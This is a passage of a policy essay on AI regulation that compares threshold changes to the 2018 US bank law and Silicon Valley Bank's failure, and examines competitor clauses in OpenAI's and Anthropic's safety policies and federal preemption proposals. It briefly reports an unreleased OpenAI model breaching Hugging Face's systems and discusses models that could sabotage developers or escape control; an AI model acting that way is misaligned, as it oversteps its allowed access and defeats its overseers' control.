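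For a few duties, these conditions might not be enough. If a mistake let somebody steal the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons, the regulator couldn't undo the theft by letting the variance lapse. Marshall would presumably allow no exceptions there. But a total ban on exceptions can make a system less safe when the rule fits it badly. For instance, a law might require a kind of access log that a developer's more secure hardware can't produce. The law could let that developer use a different measure if it first proves to the regulator that the substitute protects the weights at least as well. The developer could not qualify by arguing that the required measure costs too much.

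## What happened when the line was moved for US banks

Raising the threshold for the stricter tier relieves many companies at once, whereas a variance relieves only one. Congress raised the threshold for American banks in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was among the banks that benefited. SVB failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), its main federal supervisor, then worked out how it would have fared under the old rules. No AI law has a comparable record yet.

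### The 2018 law and the 2019 rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to write stricter rules for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Labonte (2023), in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, explains that the government had rescued several large firms in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 because it feared their failure would harm everyone else. The rules covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses), liquidity (its supply of cash and assets it can sell quickly), and stress tests (estimates of how it would cope with a severe downturn).

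In 2018 Congress raised the automatic line to $250 billion. It let the Fed keep applying the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, so the agency could have left the requirements SVB would later face largely unchanged. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, took the law as an instruction to relax the rules. Testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2023) quotes a speech in which he told bankers that Congress "wants to see action".

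The Fed's 2019 rule sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories, based on their total assets and on four other signs of risk, such as international activity and reliance on short-term borrowing. Category I covers banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. Category IV, which has the lightest requirements, covers most of those with less than $250 billion. SVB entered Category IV in June 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion.

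### What changed for a bank of SVB's size

The chapter on regulation in the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure compares the requirements the bank faced in March 2023 with those it would have faced if the rules had not changed since 2018.

| Subject | Without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Unrealised losses on bonds held for sale reduce the bank's reported capital | The bank may leave those losses out |
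| Liquidity | Full liquidity coverage ratio; the bank's own liquidity stress test every month | No ratio yet; own test every three months |
| Stress tests by the Fed | Every year, from 2020 | Every two years, from 2024 |
| Stress tests of capital by the bank | Twice a year | None |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | Usually every two years | None |

The dates in the table matter as much as the duties. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the 2019 rule gave a bank that crossed the line a long time to prepare. The Fed would first have stress-tested SVB in 2024, more than two years after the bank entered Category IV and a year after it failed.

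Some duties didn't change. Every bank still had to hold capital worth at least 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets to pay dividends and bonuses freely. SVB met that requirement every year from 2017 to 2022.

### The liquidity shortfall

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's high-quality liquid assets by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress. Under the full version, this ratio must be at least 100 per cent. The Federal Reserve estimated SVB's ratio at 90.8 per cent in December 2022, a shortfall of about $8 billion, and at 82.6 per cent in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion.

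The percentages and the dollar amounts are consistent, since both pairs imply expected outflows of between $80 billion and $87 billion. The same table shows a lower ratio than February's in September 2022, at 73.2 per cent, and ratios below 100 per cent at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. If SVB had run its business the same way under the old rules, it would have been in breach for about a year before it failed.

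SVB might not have owed the full ratio even under the old rules, because its size alone would not have brought it under them. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* explains that the full ratio used to apply to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Other banks above $50 billion had to meet a version set at 70 per cent of the full one. SVB never reached $250 billion, so it would have owed the full ratio only because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, and the review acknowledges that it might have kept that exposure down to avoid the rule. With $9 billion abroad, it would have owed the 70 per cent version, which it met throughout the year. The best-known figure in the review therefore mostly reflects the 2019 rule's removal of the foreign-exposure test, and much less the move from $50 billion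 to $250 billion.

(The review's figures for the 70 per cent version look odd at first. Dividing December's 90.8 by 0.7 gives about 130 per cent, but the review reports 103.1. The likely reason is that a parent company can't count liquid assets held in its bank beyond what the bank itself needs. SVB passes on either calculation, because its full ratio never fell below 70.)

Another $14 billion in assets would have covered only about a tenth of the run. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. The ratio's formula assumes that only some uninsured deposits leave within 30 days, so, as the policy consultancy FedFin (2023) noted, SVB's ratio would have shown a shortfall without reaching the high-risk range. The old rule would have been more useful as an early warning, because it would have required SVB to publish its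 ratio every quarter.

The capital rule would have helped even less. Counting the losses on bonds held for sale would have cut SVB's capital by $1.9 billion, from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent of risk-weighted assets, still well above 7 per cent. Most of its losses were on bonds that it said it would hold to maturity, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted those. regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's statement that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

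### Examiners below the line

The Fed also supervises banks in groups by size, and in July 2018 it raised the minimum size for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank before it joined the group in 2021, and 20 did afterwards. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

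In November 2021 the new team found six basic problems with how SVB planned for a shortage of cash. But the old team had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and staff doubted whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon.

The higher line also seems to have influenced what examiners asked of banks below it. According to the review, policymakers' directions made examiners wary of seeming to hold smaller banks to large-bank rules too early. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, examiners dropped a planned agreement with SVB about its information technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

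The minimum capital ratios for all banks did not change, but examiners became more reluctant to press banks below the threshold for the stricter tier. Of everything in the bank record, this bears most directly on whether tiers weaken a baseline. A stricter tier can have this effect anywhere if officials start to treat its duties as things they shouldn't ask of anybody else. The evidence comes largely from interviews with staff who had some reason to blame policy for their own delays, so it should be read with caution.

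### The case that the rules were sufficient

SVB broke rules that did apply to it. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress tests, and it failed them repeatedly. Management responded in part by choosing easier assumptions for the tests. It also removed hedges that would have protected the bank when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review acknowledges that the failed tests violated an existing regulation and that supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy. The supervisors instead described the problem as "operational".

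SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months working on an agreement to make it fix the underlying problems, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the Fed's actions "inadequate given the bank's known liquidity and management deficiencies", as Smith, Masters and colleagues reported. An additional rule would probably have achieved little, because officials weren't enforcing the rules they already had.

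Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, blames supervision and bank management for Silicon Valley Bank's failure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts both causes but names inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises as the third, instead of the 2018 law.

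The Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the bank failures again because its own staff had done the first review quickly and with a limited scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Bowman announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed acting because some thought it safer to do nothing than to make a mistake, and because it was unclear who could decide. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delay.

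This finding contradicts the 2023 review's explanation of why supervisors were slow, but not the rest of the review. It concerns delay after March 2022, so it is weak evidence about the years before, when the higher line had kept SVB out of the large-bank group. It also doesn't affect the estimate of how many more liquid assets the old rules would have required.

Starling's independence is also in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators alleged a conflict of interest because Quarles had chaired another Starling report that April. Several former Fed employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the September findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews,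 and the Fed did not release the full report with them.

Davis Polk, a law firm, criticizes the 2023 review as a rushed self-assessment by the Fed's supervisory staff. This is a little unfair, since the Federal Reserve (2023) assigned it to people who had not supervised SVB. The firm prefers a later report by the Fed's Inspector General, which another letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites as evidence that the 2019 rule was at fault. Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023) says the Inspector General's report did not attribute the supervisors' failings to the lighter rules, except during the period when SVB held between $50 billion and $100 billion. That exception covers exactly the banks that lost closer supervision when the Fed raised its line, so the two readings differ less than they seem to.

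No account has cleanly separated the causes, and the 2023 review says that doing so is "quite difficult from a single event". Its figures best support the view that the old rules would probably have exposed SVB's weakness sooner, but that someone would still have had to act on it.

### Changes since the failure

Michael Barr, who oversaw the 2023 review as vice chair for supervision, wanted to tighten the rules again for banks above $100 billion. In July 2023 the Fed and two other agencies proposed that all such banks count unrealised losses on bonds held for sale. The agencies had not adopted the proposal when Barr gave up the post in February 2025.

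The changes Bowman announced with Starling's findings concern supervision. Examiners must now report unresolved concerns to senior officials every month and have more freedom to respond to serious weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* adds that under new operating principles, staff are to prioritize the biggest threats. In testimony published on 30 November 2026, Bowman described a wider restructuring of supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

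These measures address the delay that Starling described. They help less when a bank is in a lighter tier and its examiners have collected too little information to be worried.

### Who may move an AI threshold

AI laws differ on who can revise their thresholds and in which direction.

| Law or proposal | Who reviews the threshold | How often | Direction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | At least every two years | Up only | The Under Secretary |
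| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Every year, first by 1 January 2027 | Either | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When technical change makes it necessary | Either | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| ARI's proposal | Federal regulator | On a fixed cycle | Not restricted | The regulator |

California's department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend new ones, so legislators will hear about a problem but may not fix it. The Commission can itself amend the EU's compute threshold to account for better algorithms or hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the change, and can extend that period by another three.

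ARI would require its regulator to adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, and eventually to replace it with a definition based on capability. But to qualify, a developer must also have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and the review ARI describes covers only the compute threshold. If a dangerous model became cheap enough for a company with a $60 million training budget to train, that company wouldn't qualify even if the regulator lowered the compute threshold.

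ARI's plan has a second gap. ARI wants a non-regression rule, under which a regulator may not replace a standard with one that protects less. A regulator could obey that rule and still raise the compute threshold, which would exempt some developers from the standards without weakening any of them. Congress did much the same in 2018, when it raised the threshold for the stricter bank rules. A non-regression rule therefore needs to cover who must meet a standard as well as what the standard requires.

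Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to rise as leading developers train larger models if the aim is to cover only those few developers, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of danger. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and better methods halve that figure every year. In three years it would take 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the American threshold, while the leading companies might be training at 10^28. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill uses catastrophic risk as its criterion, so a power only to raise the threshold doesn't suit it.

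An increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then discovered a dangerous model at 5 × 10^26, the bill would give no express power to lower the threshold again. A court might allow the Under Secretary to repeal the earlier regulation, but developers between the old and new thresholds would have good reason to sue.

### The case for raise-only powers

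The main argument for a raise-only power is that an agency shouldn't be able to extend its own reach. Regulators gain staff and influence as they take on more companies, so they may find reasons to lower a line. Even developers in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier face daily fines, so it is reasonable to want elected legislators to vote before a company becomes liable for them. A raise-only power also lets a small developer plan ahead, since only Congress could bring it under the law at its present size.

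It also fits the sponsors' aims. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models.

But in the bank case, the Fed erred on the side of leniency. It had the power to apply the full rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and it chose lighter ones. This is a single example, under leaders who favoured lighter regulation, but it suggests that a law should guard against weak regulation as well as overreach.

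Congress is also slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After SVB failed, Barr could propose stricter rules for banks above $100 billion without new legislation, because the 2018 Act had left the Fed that power. But an Under Secretary who discovered a dangerous model below the compute threshold would have to ask Congress for a new law.

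The 2018 Act offers a better way to address the worry about overreach. It lets the Fed extend the stricter rules to smaller banks, but not to those with less than $100 billion in assets. The FRONTIER Act could likewise let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold, but not below 10^25 FLOP, and only after publishing evidence that the models this would add pose a catastrophic risk. Most start-ups would stay below that limit, and companies between it and the current threshold would know that they might be covered one day. The bill already delays any increase in the threshold for at least 180 days after publication, and the same delay could apply to a reduction.

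The bill avoids the long transition that left SVB untested. Once the law has been in force for a year, a developer that becomes "large" would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. That is tight for a company that has never written a framework, but a laboratory can train and release several models in the time SVB had before its first stress test.

### Bank size and company size

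The most important limit of the comparison with banks concerns size. When a bank fails, its depositors and lenders can't lose more than it owes them, so its size roughly caps the direct losses, though panic can spread to other banks. An AI developer's revenue doesn't cap the damage it can cause, since a laboratory with $4 million in sales could lose control of a model that does billions of dollars of damage.

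Size turned out to be a crude guide to risk even for banks. SVB was unusually fragile because 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured and its customers were technology companies that knew the same investors. A bank of equal size with insured household deposits would have been much safer. If a line based on assets can miss that difference, one based on an AI company's revenue will probably miss more of what makes a company risky.

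The public also stands to lose more when an AI developer drops out of the stricter tier than when a bank does. Below the line, SVB still had capital requirements and government examiners, who found many of its problems. A frontier developer below California's revenue line has no examiner and no safety standard to meet. The government was also able to limit the damage from SVB's failure by guaranteeing every deposit within days, but no guarantee could undo a mass-casualty attack.

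Banking's record is hard to apply to AI because bank regulators have more data to work with. The Fed could recalculate SVB's position under the old rules because the bank had been filing detailed monthly liquidity reports since January 2022. If a small frontier developer's model caused a disaster in California, investigators might find no test results and be unable to tell whether the stricter tier would have helped.

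## Competition between developers and federal override of state law

A baseline can weaken even if the regulator grants no variances and never moves a threshold. Developers may relax their own safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model without them. Congress may also pass a weaker federal law that replaces the state laws setting the baseline.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause for the first case. If another company develops or releases a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of danger without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

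- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition allows a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon and the rival's blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could lower its rate to 61 per cent and still satisfy the condition. Only the first condition would prevent that, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as the framework came out.

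Other companies' models can also affect ordinary release decisions, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already pose when it reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that review, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer. It described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless every relevant company adopted them. It also said the company's own adoption might depend on what others did.

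No company appears to have used such a clause. OpenAI would have to announce using its clause, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a rival had influenced an ordinary release decision. The clause may also change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI's own incidents seem to have affected its safeguards more than its rivals did in 2026. It changed its practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after finding that another model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 November it published further safeguards, reported by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research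 model's output within 35 seconds.

### What Anthropic will do alone

METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve company policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's set both. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, changed the whole policy to take account of rivals. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

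For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, there is a large difference between what Anthropic would do alone and what it recommends for the industry. Alone, it would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

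The policy's appendix on competitors covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it commits to delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic commits to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

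That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it did not commit to pausing.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Test results had often been too ambiguous to persuade others that a model was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company might be unable to meet its highest safety levels alone, because RAND judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for openly changing the commitment instead of defining those levels so that they were easy to meet.

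Critics mostly object that Anthropic's earlier policy was a commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the company could have stated a conditional policy from the start, and called the change "massive" because readers had taken the old policy as unconditional. The post and the commenter can both be right, because a warning that a promise may change is different from a promise that applies only if others make it too. People outside the company may have relied on the promise being unconditional.

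The change doesn't by itself alter Anthropic's legal duties, because the company handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. But if a large developer put a clause on rivals in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the developer could lower a safeguard without breaking its framework, and perhaps without having to publish a justification, because the framework's text wouldn't have changed.

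### Whether acting alone reduces risk

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Total risk might then rise. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

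The argument holds for only some dangers. For example, two equally large developers, A and B, might each have models that carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a user, for a total of about 2 per cent. A then adds a safeguard that cuts the risk per user by 80 per cent, but it annoys customers and 30 per cent of them move to B. If risk is proportional to the number of users, A's risk falls to 0.14 per cent and B's rises to 1.3 per cent. The total falls to 1.44 per cent, even though A has lost nearly a third of its business.

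Attackers aren't typical customers, though. If everyone who wants a weapon goes to B when A refuses, the total stays at 2 per cent and A has lost its customers without reducing it. This is the companies' best argument, but it depends on B's model being about as useful for the attack, which A would have to show with evidence about the specific danger.

A developer's model might sabotage the developer's own systems or escape its control. A competitor can't take over that risk by serving the developer's customers, so a safeguard against it lowers total risk by as much as it lowers the developer's own, unless the competitor becomes more reckless in response. Competition is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax controls on its internal use of a model.

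A long pause is a harder case, because A could fall so far behind that it has no influence on how anyone builds the next generation. But every developer can make the same argument. If each waits for the others to go first, none adopts the safeguard, even though all might prefer that everyone did.

### How a weaker rival affects the stricter tier

To see what a law changes, suppose the same two developers now each have 10 billion dollars in yearly revenue. A safeguard costs 1 billion a year and delays releases, so a developer that adopts it alone also loses 3 billion in sales to the other.

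| Who adopts the safeguard | A's revenue after its cost | B's revenue after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Only A | $6 billion | $13 billion |
| Both | $9 billion | $9 billion |

Compared with neither company adopting the safeguard, A loses 4 billion dollars if it adopts it alone and 1 billion if B adopts it too, so three-quarters of the 4 billion comes from being the only adopter. If the law requires the safeguard only in the stricter tier and B is below the threshold, A could gain 4 billion by avoiding it. That gives A reason to seek a variance, lobby for a higher threshold or interpret the duty narrowly. If a baseline binds both, each would gain only 1 billion from its repeal, though they might still lobby for that together. A variance for A alone would still be worth 4 billion, because A would earn 13 billion instead of 9. A common baseline therefore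 reduces the incentive to avoid the safeguard only if the regulator refuses such requests.

Under California's revenue test, a developer that took 3 billion dollars in sales would not stay in the lower tier for long. A developer that earns more than 500 million dollars in a year joins the stricter tier the following January. That threshold is less than 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 60 billion dollars. Paid products from lower-tier developers therefore probably put only modest commercial pressure on large developers, except during a year of very fast growth. Free open-weight models are different because they can draw customers away from large developers without earning their own developers any revenue.

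A rival inside the stricter tier can exert more pressure, because each large developer writes its own framework and their duties can therefore be very different in practice. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework in general terms. A competitor with a detailed framework must follow all of it. If that competitor is losing sales, it can shorten its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

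Auditors may compete in the same way. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, but the developers choose and pay the auditor themselves. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who can cause their customers the least trouble. Requiring all large developers to be audited protects little unless someone also sets a minimum standard for the audits.

Competition between developers makes duties that delay a release the hardest to keep in a stricter tier alone, which suggests that these duties most need to apply to every developer. A company can pay for an annual audit without releasing its models any later, so a rival that skips the audit saves some money but gains little time. A required test before release delays a model by weeks, giving a head start to any rival that doesn't have to run it.

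A common baseline can also make model weights easier to protect. Anthropic notes that if credible rules bound the whole industry, developers would not have to treat each other as threats when securing their weights. According to its appendix, one competitor with weak safeguards is currently enough to release Anthropic from its second promise to delay. A law that made every competitor prove its safeguards would also bring that promise into effect.

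A developer that sells nothing in the United States and publishes its weights abroad is largely beyond the reach of a federal baseline, and American companies will cite such developers when they ask for relief from its requirements. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI called in September 2026 for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines" for safeguards, partly to solve this collective-action problem. Until such standards exist, a regulator needs to distinguish foreign rivals that cancel the benefit of a safeguard from those that only make the safeguard less profitable.

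### Federal minimums and federal maximums

In the United States, Congress could set a common baseline. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. If the federal law displaces even stricter state requirements, its baseline is a maximum as well as a minimum.

A federal rule might require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If the rule is a minimum, a state may still require a report within 24 hours, and developers that operate there must meet the shorter deadline. If it is also a maximum, the 72-hour deadline applies everywhere and the state's rule has no effect. A state deadline of 15 days would make no practical difference in either case, although a developer might have to send the state a second copy of its report.

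The proposals before Congress moved towards a minimum standard during 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have overridden every state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock found that no existing preemption law uses this phrase, so it was unclear how widely courts would apply it. He called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. In his view, a fair trade would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports only in return for strong federal rules on the same three subjects.

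The FRONTIER Act of July is close to that. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in those three areas where they concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. The clause appears to reach existing laws too, since the office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal penalties.

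Even a one-to-one trade would leave some developers with fewer duties. Suppose a frontier developer earned 600 million dollars last year and spent 900 million on AI over three years. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. It would not meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a large developer, so the Act would not require a framework, and California no longer could. But the Act would shorten the developer's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

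Trahan's revised version from November would turn the federal rule into a minimum, because stricter state laws would stay in force.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Anthropic shared its draft bill with a small number of congressional offices before a version reached the press in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the bill in his newsletter thezvi, called it similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger preemption of state law and weaker enforcement. One critic he quotes says the bill would stop states from regulating disclosure of frontier risks, third-party evaluation or incident reporting, and would therefore replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

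Nathan Calvin, another critic, objected most to a provision that he read as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Only the federal government could then suspend one. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that no alternative would prevent it. The court would also weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. The states' power mattered in practice because eight states were then suing OpenAI and asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

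Anthropic's June framework opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the federal draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's reasoning it should not have preempted any state law.

Bullock was milder, calling the draft a fairly reasonable bill that improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors a continuing role and better access to information. But it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and didn't require auditors to have a licence. He also offered a reason to limit federal power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad authority to shut models down. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too, and if anything the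 risk of federal abuse is a reason to keep them.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced by thezvi. He wrote that preemption should be narrow and that the draft preserved whistleblower laws, child protection and liability under state common law. He said Anthropic would revise the text to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. California requires no report when a loss of control injures nobody, so the draft is stricter on this point.

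Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for federal preemption. But that Act also requires the federal regulator to ensure adequate protection, regardless of the cost to plant owners. A draft that grants almost no rulemaking power offers states little comparable in return for the authority they would lose.

The draft would reportedly bind only the largest developers. If its preemption clause bars state rules for all frontier developers, smaller ones would no longer have California's baseline duties on transparency and incident reporting, and would gain no federal ones. The clause should displace a state duty only for developers that have an equivalent federal duty.

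### ARI's rule of equivalence

ARI's blueprint treats preemption as a way to avoid duplicate work. Meeting a federal duty would also satisfy a state requirement, but only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects at least as well. States could still pass stricter laws. Compliance would give a developer no immunity from lawsuits, and the whole law would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

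| Proposal | What happens to state rules on the same subject | May states be stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Displaced for three years, along with other laws on AI development | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Displaced in three areas | Not in those areas |
| Trahan's revision (November outline) | Stricter laws stay in force | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft (autumn) | Displaced in three similar areas, with changes promised | Not in those areas |
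| ARI's blueprint (August) | Federal compliance satisfies them if it protects as well | Yes |

In July, ARI was slightly more willing to accept preemption than it was in its own blueprint a month later. It set out conditions that any federal law must meet before displacing a state law on frontier AI. If the law met them, ARI would accept narrow preemption of rules on subjects such as model testing and evaluator accreditation.

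Equivalence would remove most of the cost of having many state laws. If ten states each required a $2 million annual audit, a developer might have to pay $20 million a year. Under ARI's rule, it would pay $2 million for a federal audit at least as protective as each of the ten. It would pay more only if a state required something stricter.

It will sometimes be hard to decide whether federal and state requirements are equivalent. A confidential federal report due in 72 hours arrives sooner than a state report due in 15 days, but the state may publish a summary of its reports, so neither requirement is clearly more protective. ARI's July conditions would resolve such doubts in favour of the states. This would protect the baseline but cause more disputes and some duplication.

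### The case for one national rule

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that states first develop common rules, that Congress then adopt them nationwide, and that federal law displace state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". It argues that the risks are national and often international, and that a single framework would combine strong safeguards with certainty for companies.

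There are reasons for federal override besides the convenience of large companies. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so if one state bans a model, people in the other forty-nine could in effect lose access to it too. Small developers also have fewer lawyers to help them comply with many sets of rules. The federal government has access to classified information on weapons and much more experience than any state in writing technical regulations. Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a complex audit system for companies based elsewhere, however well its legislature drafted the law.

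Most of these are reasons to have a federal law, and a federal minimum would satisfy them. Only the first really supports a maximum. It is strongest for outright bans and much weaker for duties to disclose or report, because a developer can send New York an extra document without changing its model for anybody else.

The most persuasive argument for a federal maximum may be political. Cimino notes that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI safety law that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. If Congress won't pass a baseline without a maximum, states might reasonably accept both in exchange for strong rules. Mowshowitz thinks states would now be giving up too much, because support for regulation grew during 2026 and the next Congress will probably offer better terms. That seems a reasonable expectation, since Democrats are due to control both chambers in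 January 2027, though presidents can veto bills.

OpenAI's history of the laws also counts against a federal maximum. OpenAI describes the states as laboratories whose work produced the consensus it wants Congress to adopt. Illinois added an annual audit to California's model, and New York shortened the deadline for incident reports. Neither state could have done so if Congress had made California's law the national maximum in 2025.

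A federal maximum also leaves the public dependent on one regulator. Bullock notes that the Commerce Department might not make AI safety a priority, since its secretary had signalled scepticism about it. If a federal minimum goes unenforced, California can still sue under its own law. Under a maximum, California could sue only if Congress had let states enforce the federal rule, as the FRONTIER Act would. Even then, a state couldn't strengthen a standard that the department had set too low.

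### A standard that may not fall

ARI would also stop the federal regulator from weakening its own standards. Its non-regression rule lets technical requirements change, but the public may never face "lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle". The regulator also couldn't drop any of the five risk areas the statute would list: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). The non-regression rule is nearly the reverse of a clause on rivals, because another developer's weak safeguards could never justify a lower margin.

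The distinction between requirements and margins is sensible, because a rule that froze every technical requirement would force companies to pay for obsolete safeguards. For example, a first standard might require staff to read every conversation that a filter flags. If an automated system later caught the same attacks, the regulator could drop that requirement and keep the same level of protection.

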